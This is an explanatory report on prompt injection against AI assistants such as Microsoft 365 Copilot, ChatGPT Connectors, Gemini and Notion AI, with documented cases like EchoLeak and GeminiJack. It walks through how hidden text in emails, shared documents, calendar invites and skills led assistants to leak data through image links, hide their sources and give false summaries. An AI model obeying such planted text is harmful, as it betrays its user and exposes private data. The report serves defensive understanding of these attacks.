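# Prompt injection attack surfaces in AI assistants, including collaborative and coding features

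## How an assistant comes to follow text its user did not write

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that the system's designer or user did not intend it to follow. It matters most for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot or GitHub Copilot, which read material on a person's behalf and often act on it. An assistant may read an email, a shared spreadsheet, a web page, a comment on a piece of code, or a note it stored last month. People other than the user can write into most of these, and their words reach the model as text, just as the user's instructions do. Any feature that lets an outsider's text reach the model is an injection surface.

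### What the model receives

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that software converts into numbers. It predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the end and repeats. The model's context is everything it processes before producing its next output. The person using an assistant sees a chat window, a document and perhaps a list of connected services, but the model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens.

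OpenAI publishes the exact layout of that sequence for its gpt-oss models in a guide to what it calls the harmony response format. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence opens with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning wanted. A developer message follows, with an instruction to keep a friendly tone and descriptions of three tools. Next come the user's question, the model's note that it needs the weather tool, and a tool call, which is an action that the model requests and the surrounding software carries out. The software appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and passes the whole string back to the model, which continues from the end. Special markers separate the messages and label each with a role. If instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and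 tool messages.

Suppose the weather service returned a temperature along with a sentence telling the assistant to recommend a certain umbrella shop. The label would mark that sentence as tool output, the lowest rank, but whether the assistant followed it would depend on how the model responded to the label. No separate component inside the model checks which tokens may be treated as instructions. The model learned the ranking in training, along with the rest of its behaviour, and can apply it incorrectly.

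Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly role labels affect the internal states of four open models. They trained simple classifiers, called role probes, on a model's internal states while it processed identical web text under different role labels. Because only the label varied, the probes could learn only the label's effect. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The probes still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being user text, depending on the model, and no more than 20 per cent of being tool text, which shows that user-like wording outweighed the tool label.

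The same probes also predicted whether injections would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent among the injections the probes rated least user-like to 70 per cent among those rated most user-like. The four models are of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the figures should not be assumed to apply to the leading commercial assistants. They do give a concrete reason why an injection can succeed even when its text is correctly labelled.

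### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a prompt told GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence, and the model instead followed an instruction contained in the sentence. A longer prompt that warned the model about such tricks made no difference. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which pointed out that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a stranger typed. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that worked this way, and people soon got it to repeat its instructions and threaten the president.

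These were direct injections, in which the person addressing the model supplies the instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party who may never use the assistant places the instructions in content that it reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested it on a mock assistant they built with search, email, an address book and a memory, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. For Bing Chat, they put invisible text in a web page that the assistant's browser sidebar could read.

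The mock assistant forwarded an injected email to the user's contacts, and it stored an instruction in memory that took effect again in a later session. Bing Chat gave false summaries and accepted kinds of text from a page that its filter blocked when a user typed them. The attacker did not have to script the details of an attack. When told only to persuade the user to reveal a name, the model generated its own line of conversation. The tests used early-2023 software, prepared pages and mock accounts, but assistants still offer the routes the paper mapped (search results, email, memory and code).

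Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the safety rules built into a model, such as coaxing it into giving a recipe for napalm. The user is the attacker in that case, but the victim in an indirect injection. The injected request, such as forwarding a message or changing a figure, may be innocent in itself and harmful only because it comes from an attacker rather than the user.

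Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks, classify it as one. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he thought the same until an exchange on X changed his mind. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, developers who take injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as someone else's problem.

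Injected text differs from ordinary malicious code in how it takes effect, although one package can contain both. Malicious code acts when a computer executes it, while injected text does nothing until a model reads it, and even then the effect can vary between attempts. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in a comment inside a code package and opened the package in an editor running the GitHub Copilot of early 2023. A hostile package can already run code on the machine of anyone who imports it, but automated tests can't detect instructions in a comment, because comments never execute. Only a person reading the code would catch them. The attack depended heavily on the surrounding text and was much less effective inside larger applications.

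### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a fault in web software that goes back nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can make the database run it. The reliable fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the input separately, so the database engine never treats the input as a command.

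In 2022 Willison wanted language models to take instructions and data as separate inputs. One GPT-3 variant already did, but injections in the data input still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the architecture language models then used.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine handles instructions and data as different kinds of thing, so a fix can keep them separate. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions or mark certain passages as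 data, but he argues that the underlying technology has no such distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

He hedges that "never" ("very possible", "a good chance"), and he is right to. His argument establishes that present models have no built-in separation, but it does not rule out that training or a new design could produce one reliable enough to rely on. Ye and colleagues list that possibility among their open questions. The security writer Bruce Schneier expressed similar pessimism about current products more bluntly a few months earlier, after a demonstration with instructions hidden in a shared document. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier (2025) wrote of assistants that act through tools: "We have zero agentic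 AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

### Borrowed authority

David C would rather people think of the model as a confused deputy, meaning a program that has authority and is misled by a party that lacks it. The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties and had no way to state whose authority it was using for a given request.

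An assistant that reads a stranger's email while it has access to the user's whole mailbox is in much the same position. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that each request includes its own authority. When a sentence leads a language model to make a tool call, nothing comparable ties the call to the authority of whoever wrote the sentence. This is why David C uses the term "inherently confusable deputy". He also uses the idea to estimate potential damage, by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

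*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points to the same fault. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on tool use in them to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". One person did all the classification, so some of that uniformity may come from the classification scheme.

Willison offers a simpler test for data theft. He calls an assistant dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He counts network requests, loaded images, and links that the user might click as external communication, since each can carry data out of the user's control. Users can easily create this combination by accident. Many people now connect assistants to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and a user who adds one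 tool for reading mail and another for fetching web pages may have combined all three capabilities even though no single vendor did.

### Five stages from text to harm

Willison's test leaves out the moment at which somebody sets the assistant going, and it takes the model's obedience more or less for granted. A fuller account needs both. Greshake and colleagues drew a chain that starts with planted text, runs through retrieval and the user's prompt, and ends in a tool call or a misled user. With the model's compliance as a separate step, it becomes five stages:

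1. The text reaches the context. An outsider can write somewhere that the assistant reads.
2. Something activates it. A user asks a question or opens a file, or a scheduled job runs, and the assistant reads the text or gains a tool that the attack needs.
3. The model complies with the injected instruction.
4. A tool or permission is available that the instruction calls for.
5. An outlet or an action completes the harm.

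The stages are ordered by dependence more than by time. A user may have granted the stage-four permission months before anyone wrote the planted text, and that text can sit in a document or in an assistant's memory for weeks before activation puts it in the model's input. A precondition is anything that must already hold for an attack to work, including activation. Because an attack needs every stage, the chance of harm can be much smaller than the chance that the model follows the planted text.

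An invented example illustrates the stages. A product team keeps its meeting notes on a shared page that two outside contractors can also edit. On Tuesday the team discusses a launch date but doesn't settle on one. One contractor, who wants an early launch, adds a line at the bottom of the page asking any assistant that summarises it to record 1 March as the agreed date. This is stage one. The line has had no effect yet, and it will have none if a colleague notices and deletes it before an assistant reads the page.

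On Thursday a manager who missed the meeting asks her assistant for a summary. Her request is the activation, although she is only using the feature as intended. The model now has the page in its context, including the contractor's line, which it may report as part of the notes, ignore, warn her about, or follow. In this example, it follows the line. Stage four requires very little here, because the instruction needs only the permission the assistant is already using to write a summary. The harm is complete when the manager reads that the team agreed on 1 March and books a venue. Checking the page first would have prevented this last step.

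Willison's test would not have flagged this case, because no private data left the company and the assistant didn't need a way to send any out. If the line had asked for the salary file, the first three stages would look the same, but the fourth would require access to that file and the fifth a way to send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by injection between April 2023 and June 2025. He reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Such a fix applies at stage five, so it would stop the salary file from leaving but would not stop the manager from getting the wrong date.

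## Documents, email and calendar entries that an office assistant retrieves

The manager in the last example chose the page she wanted summarised, but users of office assistants often don't choose what the model reads. They ask a question, and the software searches their mail, files and calendar for anything that might help the model answer it, including text that strangers may have written.

### How a stranger's text ends up beside private data

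When a new employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot how much leave she gets, a search component looks through the material she has permission to open before the model writes an answer. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the material Copilot can search includes her mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites.

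Many search components of this kind match meanings rather than words. They convert each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages about similar things get similar embeddings. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and pastes them into the model's context along with the question and the earlier conversation. The context can then contain a passage from a stranger's email next to one from a salary spreadsheet. A permission check doesn't prevent this, because it only checks whether the employee may read each item, regardless of who wrote it.

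An attacker therefore wants an item that lies near the questions people ask. A short email has one position on the map and comes up only for questions close to it, but the software cuts a long email into chunks, each with its own position. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, wrote a test email that covered several common personnel topics and repeated its instructions under each. The team was partly guessing, because Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's retrieval works. Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

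### Getting in and staying out of sight

Only an organisation's employees can query Copilot, but in early 2025 its search included email from any sender, so an attacker needed just the victim's email address. Shared files can work the same way, because a Google document shared with a user can appear in their Drive before they open it.

A Google Calendar setting determines whether invitations are added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, expect most people to have kept the default. They also point out that the stricter settings do little against a boss, a spouse or a former friend, who are already known senders.

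Attackers have several ways to make the owner of a mailbox or calendar less likely to notice and delete a malicious item. The software that prepares a document for a model generally keeps the words but drops their colour and size, so the model receives tiny white text like any other text, while a person sees a blank space. Attackers can also put instructions in the description of a calendar event, which many people never click to open. In its email, Aim Labs instructed the "recipient" never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons. Copilot then left the email out of the sources it cited, so even a user who checked them would not have found it.

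### Theft by email, shared file and search result

EchoLeak is the best documented of these attacks. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. When the findings came out on 11 June, Microsoft issued an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

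The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email covered, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instruction to put the most sensitive item in the context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's page was allowed to load from, and the service passed the data to the attacker's server. The attack could expose anything in the context, including the earlier conversation and any files and messages Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls the attack zero-click because the victim only used Copilot normally.

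The attack got past all the Microsoft defences listed in the case study *EchoLeak* (2025): a classifier for injected prompts, a filter that removed external links, and a browser policy that restricted where images could come from. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have stopped it. His company sells protection against such attacks, but nobody seems to have contradicted him. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

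Ravia describes the fault as an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. This is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Ravia also considers EchoLeak a major advance in attack technique, while Willison (2025), in a short commentary with the same title, calls it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Willison is right about the underlying pattern, but Ravia's view also has merit, because in many earlier demonstrations the user directed the assistant to the malicious item, whereas in EchoLeak the search retrieved it.

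In August 2025 the security firm Zenity demonstrated a similar theft from ChatGPT. The attack used Connectors, which give ChatGPT access to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* illustrates their appeal with an employee who can ask questions about a company's personnel manuals instead of scrolling through them. The attack needed a Google document containing about 300 words of white text in font size one. The attacker only had to share the document with the victim to put it in place.

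The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* explains that an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of a recent meeting, could activate the hidden prompt. ChatGPT would then search the connected Drive for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to other services, and send them to an outside server as part of a web address. The attack would work only if the request led ChatGPT to the document, so TechSpot slightly overstated the risk when it wrote that the attacker would receive the keys the next time the victim used ChatGPT with Connectors enabled. OpenAI patched the specific flaw soon after Zenity reported it.

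GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma Labs found in Google's Gemini Enterprise, let an attacker choose what the assistant searched for. EchoLeak could expose only what was already in the model's context, which depended on what the employee had asked. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reproduces Noma's account of the attack. An outsider shares a document, sends an email or issues a calendar invitation that contains planted instructions. An employee searches for something routine, such as budget plans for the last quarter, and Gemini retrieves the outsider's item. Gemini then runs a second search, looking through the connected mail, calendars and documents for the terms in the planted text, and sends the results out in the address of an image.

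Noma claimed that one injection could take years of email and whole document stores, but its video shows much less information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment. Web servers commonly reject URLs longer than a few thousand characters, so a single image request could hardly carry an archive. An attacker could still choose to search for the most valuable terms.

Noma reported the flaw in June 2025 and worked with Google to resolve it by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Noma wrote in its report that the fix addressed the confusion between instructions and content in the retrieval process, but its research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed how the fix worked. The reported attack no longer succeeds, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google removed the weakness or blocked one way of exploiting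 it.

### From stolen data to opened windows

All three of those attacks send data to an attacker's server. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested what else a calendar invitation could do to Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts, and the assistants' models at the time included Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. In most tests they planted text as the title of an invitation, and in a few as the subject line of an email. The user then asked about upcoming events or recent mail.

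They sort their 14 scenarios into five classes by how far the planted text reaches:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user during one conversation.
- Long-term memory poisoning stores an instruction in the assistant's saved information, where it affects later conversations.
- Tool misuse turns the service that supplied the text against the user. An invitation leads the calendar tool to delete other events, for example.
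- Automatic agent invocation carries the attack from one Google service to another, such as from the calendar to the controls for home appliances.
- Automatic app invocation opens a separate app on an Android phone, such as Zoom or a web browser, and uses that app's permissions.

Google had tried to keep its services separate. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work, and only it may start the agents that handle calendars, mail or home devices. But the calendar agent returns its results to the orchestrator, and these included the invitation's title. The researchers worded the title so that its instruction took effect only when the user sent a later message, such as a thank-you. The orchestrator then started the home agent, as it was permitted to do, and the agent turned on the boiler.

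To rate the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risk in cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For nearly every scenario, their criteria work out like this:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
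| Expertise | A graduate's computing skills | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A frequent, ordinary request | 2 |

The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". Phishing is rated one step lower because the victim must also hand over details. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. The last column below gives the ratings the researchers expect if a developer adopts their proposed defences.

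| Scenario | Class | Risk when tested | Risk with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or toxic replies | Short-term context poisoning | High | Low |
| Spam recommendations | Short-term context poisoning | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Short-term context poisoning | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory poisoning | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Medium | Very low |
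| Opening windows | Automatic agent invocation | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on a boiler | Automatic agent invocation | High | Low |
| Controlling lights | Automatic agent invocation | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | Automatic app invocation | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | Automatic app invocation | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Medium |
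| Taking meeting details | Automatic app invocation | Very high | Medium |
| Taking emails | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Medium |
| Spreading a worm | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Medium |

The paper rates 73 per cent of the threats as high risk or above, but its list has 10 out of 14, which is 71 per cent. The researchers demonstrated 11 of the 14, several of them alarming, but did not demonstrate the other three. They argue that phishing would work because their spam demonstration already showed the user a link they had chosen. They base the disinformation threat on earlier work by the researcher Johann Rehberger, and infer that a worm is possible from their theft of email subjects.

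A more serious problem is that "likelihood" covers only how easy an attack is to mount, so "very likely" is best read as "easy to try". None of the six factors measures how often the model follows the injected instructions, and the paper reports no success rates. The factors also don't account for whether the victim owns the targeted device. Few people have windows that Google Home can open, and the app attacks work only on Android.

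The improved ratings seem even less reliable. The proposed defences include comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, asking for confirmation when the two differ, and limiting how many agents one request can start. The researchers assume that an attacker facing all of these would need specialist knowledge of AI, expensive computing power, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. With those assumptions, the average score falls to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack is no longer rated "unlikely". If any one score were a point higher, video streaming and email theft would be rated high again.

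Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement of 26 June, Google listed user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected text. It said these had reached all users before publication. Google also said the defences held when it reran the original prompts along with many variations, but the test was internal and it published no figures. The statement describes the scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

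### When the office suite is the outlet

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations, this time with the planted text in the event's description. According to Android Authority, even a simple question, such as whether the user was free on Saturday, made Gemini scan all the calendar's events, including the attacker's. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a chosen day, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and told the user that the slot was free.

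The attacker read the data in the new event Gemini created, without any image loading or link being opened. The Hacker News, citing Miggo's findings, reported that many company calendar configurations made the event visible to outsiders who had sent the invitation. A filter on web addresses can't stop this, because the data never leaves Google Calendar. Creating an event is also a common request from Gemini users.

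The attack also got past the separate model that Google uses to spot malicious prompts, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google confirmed the flaw and has since fixed it. If Miggo ran its test after the changes of mid-2025, the new confirmations did not cover creating an event. The attack used plain sentences, which counts against the assumption that getting past a vendor's safeguards takes months and a cluster of expensive processors. However, Miggo tested Google's deployed system, not the full set of defences that Nassi and colleagues proposed.

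PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack that sent stolen data through the victim's own messages. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 assistant that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

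The attack used a skill, a file of instructions that Cowork loads for certain kinds of task. The victim had uploaded the skill from elsewhere, and five of its 81 lines were the attacker's. When she asked for a recap of her week, Cowork collected download links for her recent files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message to her. Anyone who had the links could use them without logging in. When she opened the message, the images loaded, which sent the links to the attacker. Cowork never asked for approval, and its record of the task did not show the message's harmful content.

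The attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor first ran it with Cowork choosing automatically between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Opus 4.7 fixed as the model, the same text worked again and Cowork leaked more files, because the stronger model searched more thoroughly. Five trials is a small sample. More importantly, a skill is a file the assistant is meant to obey, so the result is weak evidence of how Opus 4.7 would treat the same lines in a stranger's email. PromptArmor expects other sources, such as web pages, to work as well, but the attack it documents in detail used a skill, which requires more from the victim than receiving an invitation.

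PromptArmor published the problem as a design risk rather than as a bug, and it reports no fix from Microsoft. It had separately disclosed a vulnerability that let data out of Cowork's isolated working environment. For the design risk, it recommends reducing what users can access. Administrators can also block downloads from SharePoint sites, but employees can then no longer open the affected files in the Word or Excel apps. Scheduled tasks increase the risk because a weekly recap can carry out the attack each time it runs, with nobody watching.

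### An email that asks for something

Much office mail consists of requests, so the boundary of prompt injection is harder to draw here than in most of these attacks. Suppose a supplier emails a user to ask that the signed contract be sent to a new email address by Friday. If the user asks for a summary of her inbox, a good assistant reports the request and who made it. An assistant that sent the contract would be following an instruction its user never meant it to follow. The failure would be the same if the supplier were honest and had not written the email with an AI assistant in mind.

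The wording of an email or calendar invite isn't enough to distinguish injected instructions from legitimate requests. Aim Labs got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* noted that Miggo's text was something a user might plausibly ask Gemini to do. A filter strict enough to catch both would also catch many ordinary requests from colleagues.

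Ravia's idea of a scope violation comes closer, but it has to apply to what the assistant does. Applied to the email alone, it would also flag the supplier's honest request, which refers to a contract outside the message. A better test is whether the assistant used private data on an outsider's instructions, though this, like Willison's test, doesn't catch the contractor's false launch date.

The user's request also matters. If she tells the assistant to deal with the requests in her inbox, she may want it to send the contract. But a new address is a familiar sign of fraud, and a careful secretary would ring the supplier before sending anything there. The assistant can't learn from the email whether the address is genuine, because whoever wrote the email supplied it. It could ask the user to confirm, which would help if it made clear that the address came from the email and that she hadn't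 used it before.

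## Shared editing in documents, spreadsheets and notebooks

A passage in a shared document may have no visible author, unlike the supplier's email, whose sender the assistant could name when asking the user to confirm. For example, several people might edit a file over a few weeks, and one of them might paste in a table from a website. The result reads as a single text, and an assistant often receives it that way too.

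### Many authors, one user's permissions

An assistant in a document's side panel acts for whoever opened the panel, with that person's access. Suppose the contractor who wanted an early launch can also edit the team's budget spreadsheet, but can't open any of the company's other files. If he asks the assistant about the budget, it can use only what he can see. If the finance director asks the same question, it can use what she can see, which may include the payroll. Any instructions he left in the sheet then reach the model in her session, even if he didn't know who would ask or when.

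With both retrieval and shared editing, one person can write the text that an assistant reads when someone else asks it a question. Shared editing makes this routine because an outsider has a legitimate reason to write in the file, and his colleagues regularly need to ask the assistant about it.

People can usually find out who wrote each part of a shared document. Google Docs puts a name on each comment, and its version history attributes each change to an account, but the model may receive none of this information. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a research system in which a person and an AI agent write a document together. It lists the agent's inputs as the current document, the chat history, a log of the writing and some reminders about the state of the work. The document is supplied as text with tags for headings, paragraphs and inline elements, and the description doesn't mention any label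 showing who wrote each paragraph. Commercial products may give the model more information than this prototype does.

Keeping the names would help only partly. If a line were labeled with the contractor's name, a model could give it less weight than the director's request, but Ye and colleagues' experiments with role labels suggest that models don't always follow such labels. The recorded author can also be wrong, as when a user pastes a table from a website and the version history lists the user as its author.

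Colleagues have a similar problem with text that an assistant wrote. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) compared ways of sharing prompts in a collaborative editor. In one version, collaborators see only a label saying that AI generated the passage. A colleague who finds an odd paragraph can't compare it with what the user asked for, and so may miss that something else influenced the assistant.

### Who can write where

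The table uses the access levels in Google's editors. People with comment access can leave comments and, in Docs, suggest edits, but they can't change the text.

| Part of the file | Who can write it | When an assistant may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Body text | Anyone with edit access, and the author of anything an editor pastes in | When a user asks about the file or a search retrieves it |
| Comments | Anyone with comment or edit access | When a user asks it to deal with them, or the product sends them along with the text |
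| Suggested edits | Anyone with comment or edit access | When the product sends pending changes along with the text |
| Speaker notes | Anyone with edit access | When it summarises the slides |
| Cells | Anyone with edit access, and any outside source that feeds the sheet | When a user asks about the workbook, even about another tab |
| Imported files | Whoever made the file | When a user uploads the file or asks for help with its contents |

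Comments are hard to handle safely because many of them are instructions. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) observes that co-authors place requests for change next to the text they concern. A user who tells an assistant to work through the comments is asking it to obey everyone who left one. That is fine when a comment says "shorten this paragraph", but riskier when an outside reviewer asks for the client list. The assistant can't tell which requests are acceptable without knowing who made them and what that person is allowed to see. The paper proposes linking each revision to the comment that prompted it, which would show afterwards who had asked for a change but wouldn't prevent it.

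A suggested edit is not part of the document until an editor accepts it. But if the software converts the file to plain text without marking pending suggestions, the model receives them as body text, even when they come from someone who has permission only to suggest edits. This is an inference about how such software could behave. The attacks researchers have demonstrated in shared files mostly use body text, speaker notes, cells and uploads.

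An edit can also trigger the assistant. CoWriter's agent runs when the user sends a message, and a monitoring component can start it after the document changes. In a product that worked this way with several human authors, one author's edit could start an assistant acting for another.

### Early findings in Google's editors

Google added AI features to Docs in 2023, including summaries, and Johann Rehberger tested them on a document containing a hidden instruction. He writes in *Google Docs AI Features*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that instead of a summary, the feature produced a false malware warning with a phone number to call. He reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Google closed it as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

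Rehberger thought the impact was probably limited. The feature could only write text for the person who asked, so the attack depended on that person believing the warning. He expected more serious problems as Google added capabilities. He also pointed out that a summary could go wrong without an attacker, if the model treated ordinary text in the document as an instruction.

A year later, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found the same weakness across more of Google's products. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) put instructions in the speaker notes of a presentation, and Gemini returned a poem built around a pop lyric instead of a summary. The software passed the notes to the model, though a colleague looking through the slides might never read them.

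In this attack, Gemini in Slides began summarising as soon as the researchers opened its side panel, without waiting for a question. The attack needed no other activation, and a user might open the panel just to see what the assistant offers.

Martin and Yeung then noticed that their planted text sometimes affected Gemini in Google Drive too. They put two documents in one Drive account, a rant about bananas and a file with planted instructions. When they asked for a summary of the rant, Gemini followed the instructions in the other file.

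Next they shared the planted file with a second account, which had no document about bananas. When asked for one, Gemini correctly replied that there wasn't any, but it offered to summarise the shared file. After they renamed the file to mention bananas, Gemini responded to a request for a summary with the attacker's output. The new name made the planted text a good match for a likely question, much as the repeated personnel topics did in Aim Labs' EchoLeak email.

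Google again classified the results as intended behaviour and told HiddenLayer that it already knew about the Slides problem. Neither the Slides nor the Drive test stole data or changed a file. Both show how Gemini behaved in 2024, before the defences Google announced in 2025.

### Notion AI and the approval that came too late

An assistant that can edit the file it reads has more ways to do harm. Notion, a service for shared notes, documents and databases, added AI agents in version 3.0 in September 2025. Willison described an attack that Abi Raghuram published the day after the release, in which white text in a PDF made an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 put client data into a web address and pass that address to the search tool. The Decoder (2025) reported that Notion responded by requiring users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it.

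A few months later, an attack succeeded even though it triggered an approval prompt. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a user uploads a candidate's CV and asks for help updating the notes in a hiring tracker. The CV is a PDF containing instructions in tiny white text, covered by a white image. Following these instructions, Notion AI collects the tracker's text, adds it to a web address that the attacker controls, and inserts an image with that address into the page.

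Notion AI then asked the user whether to trust the external site, but it had already saved the edit to the page. The user's browser had tried to load the image, and that request had sent the data to the attacker's server, so rejecting the edit could not prevent the theft. The stolen text included salary expectations, feedback on candidates, details of the role and the company's diversity hiring goals.

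The attack needed the user to upload the CV and ask for help with it, both normal parts of recruitment. It also needed access to the tracker and a page that loaded outside images automatically. Notion used another language model to scan uploads for malicious text. PromptArmor focused on how the data got out rather than on getting past the scanner, and it gives no success rate. It argues that an attacker could avoid the scanner by putting the instructions in a web page, a Notion page or a connected source, none of which appeared to be scanned. The Notion page matters most for shared editing, since any collaborator with edit access could add the instructions.

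PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other firms. Five days later the report was closed as "Not Applicable", apparently by HackerOne's staff before it reached Notion. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion contacted it the same day. Notion had a fix in production by that night and confirmed this to PromptArmor on 8 January.

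The confirmed fix covers document edits by the AI, but Notion's confirmation, as PromptArmor relays it, doesn't mention the drafting assistant in Notion Mail. PromptArmor had found that this assistant could load outside images in a draft, which could leak the user's request or other pages they had mentioned. That attack was narrower because the assistant seemed to read only the Notion material the user named, so the user would also have had to name the page with the planted text.

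### Spreadsheets that send data and run scripts

Text enters spreadsheets from more sources than most people keep track of. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists copied web tables, suppliers' templates, tools that turn incoming emails into rows, and exports from other business software. Text that a job applicant types into a free-text box on a recruitment site may also end up in a spreadsheet the applicant never sees. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers, so it has an interest in making the list long, but these are all ordinary ways to fill a spreadsheet.

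Spreadsheet formulas can also leak data. For example, a formula that displays an image from a web address can do so in the same way as the image in EchoLeak.

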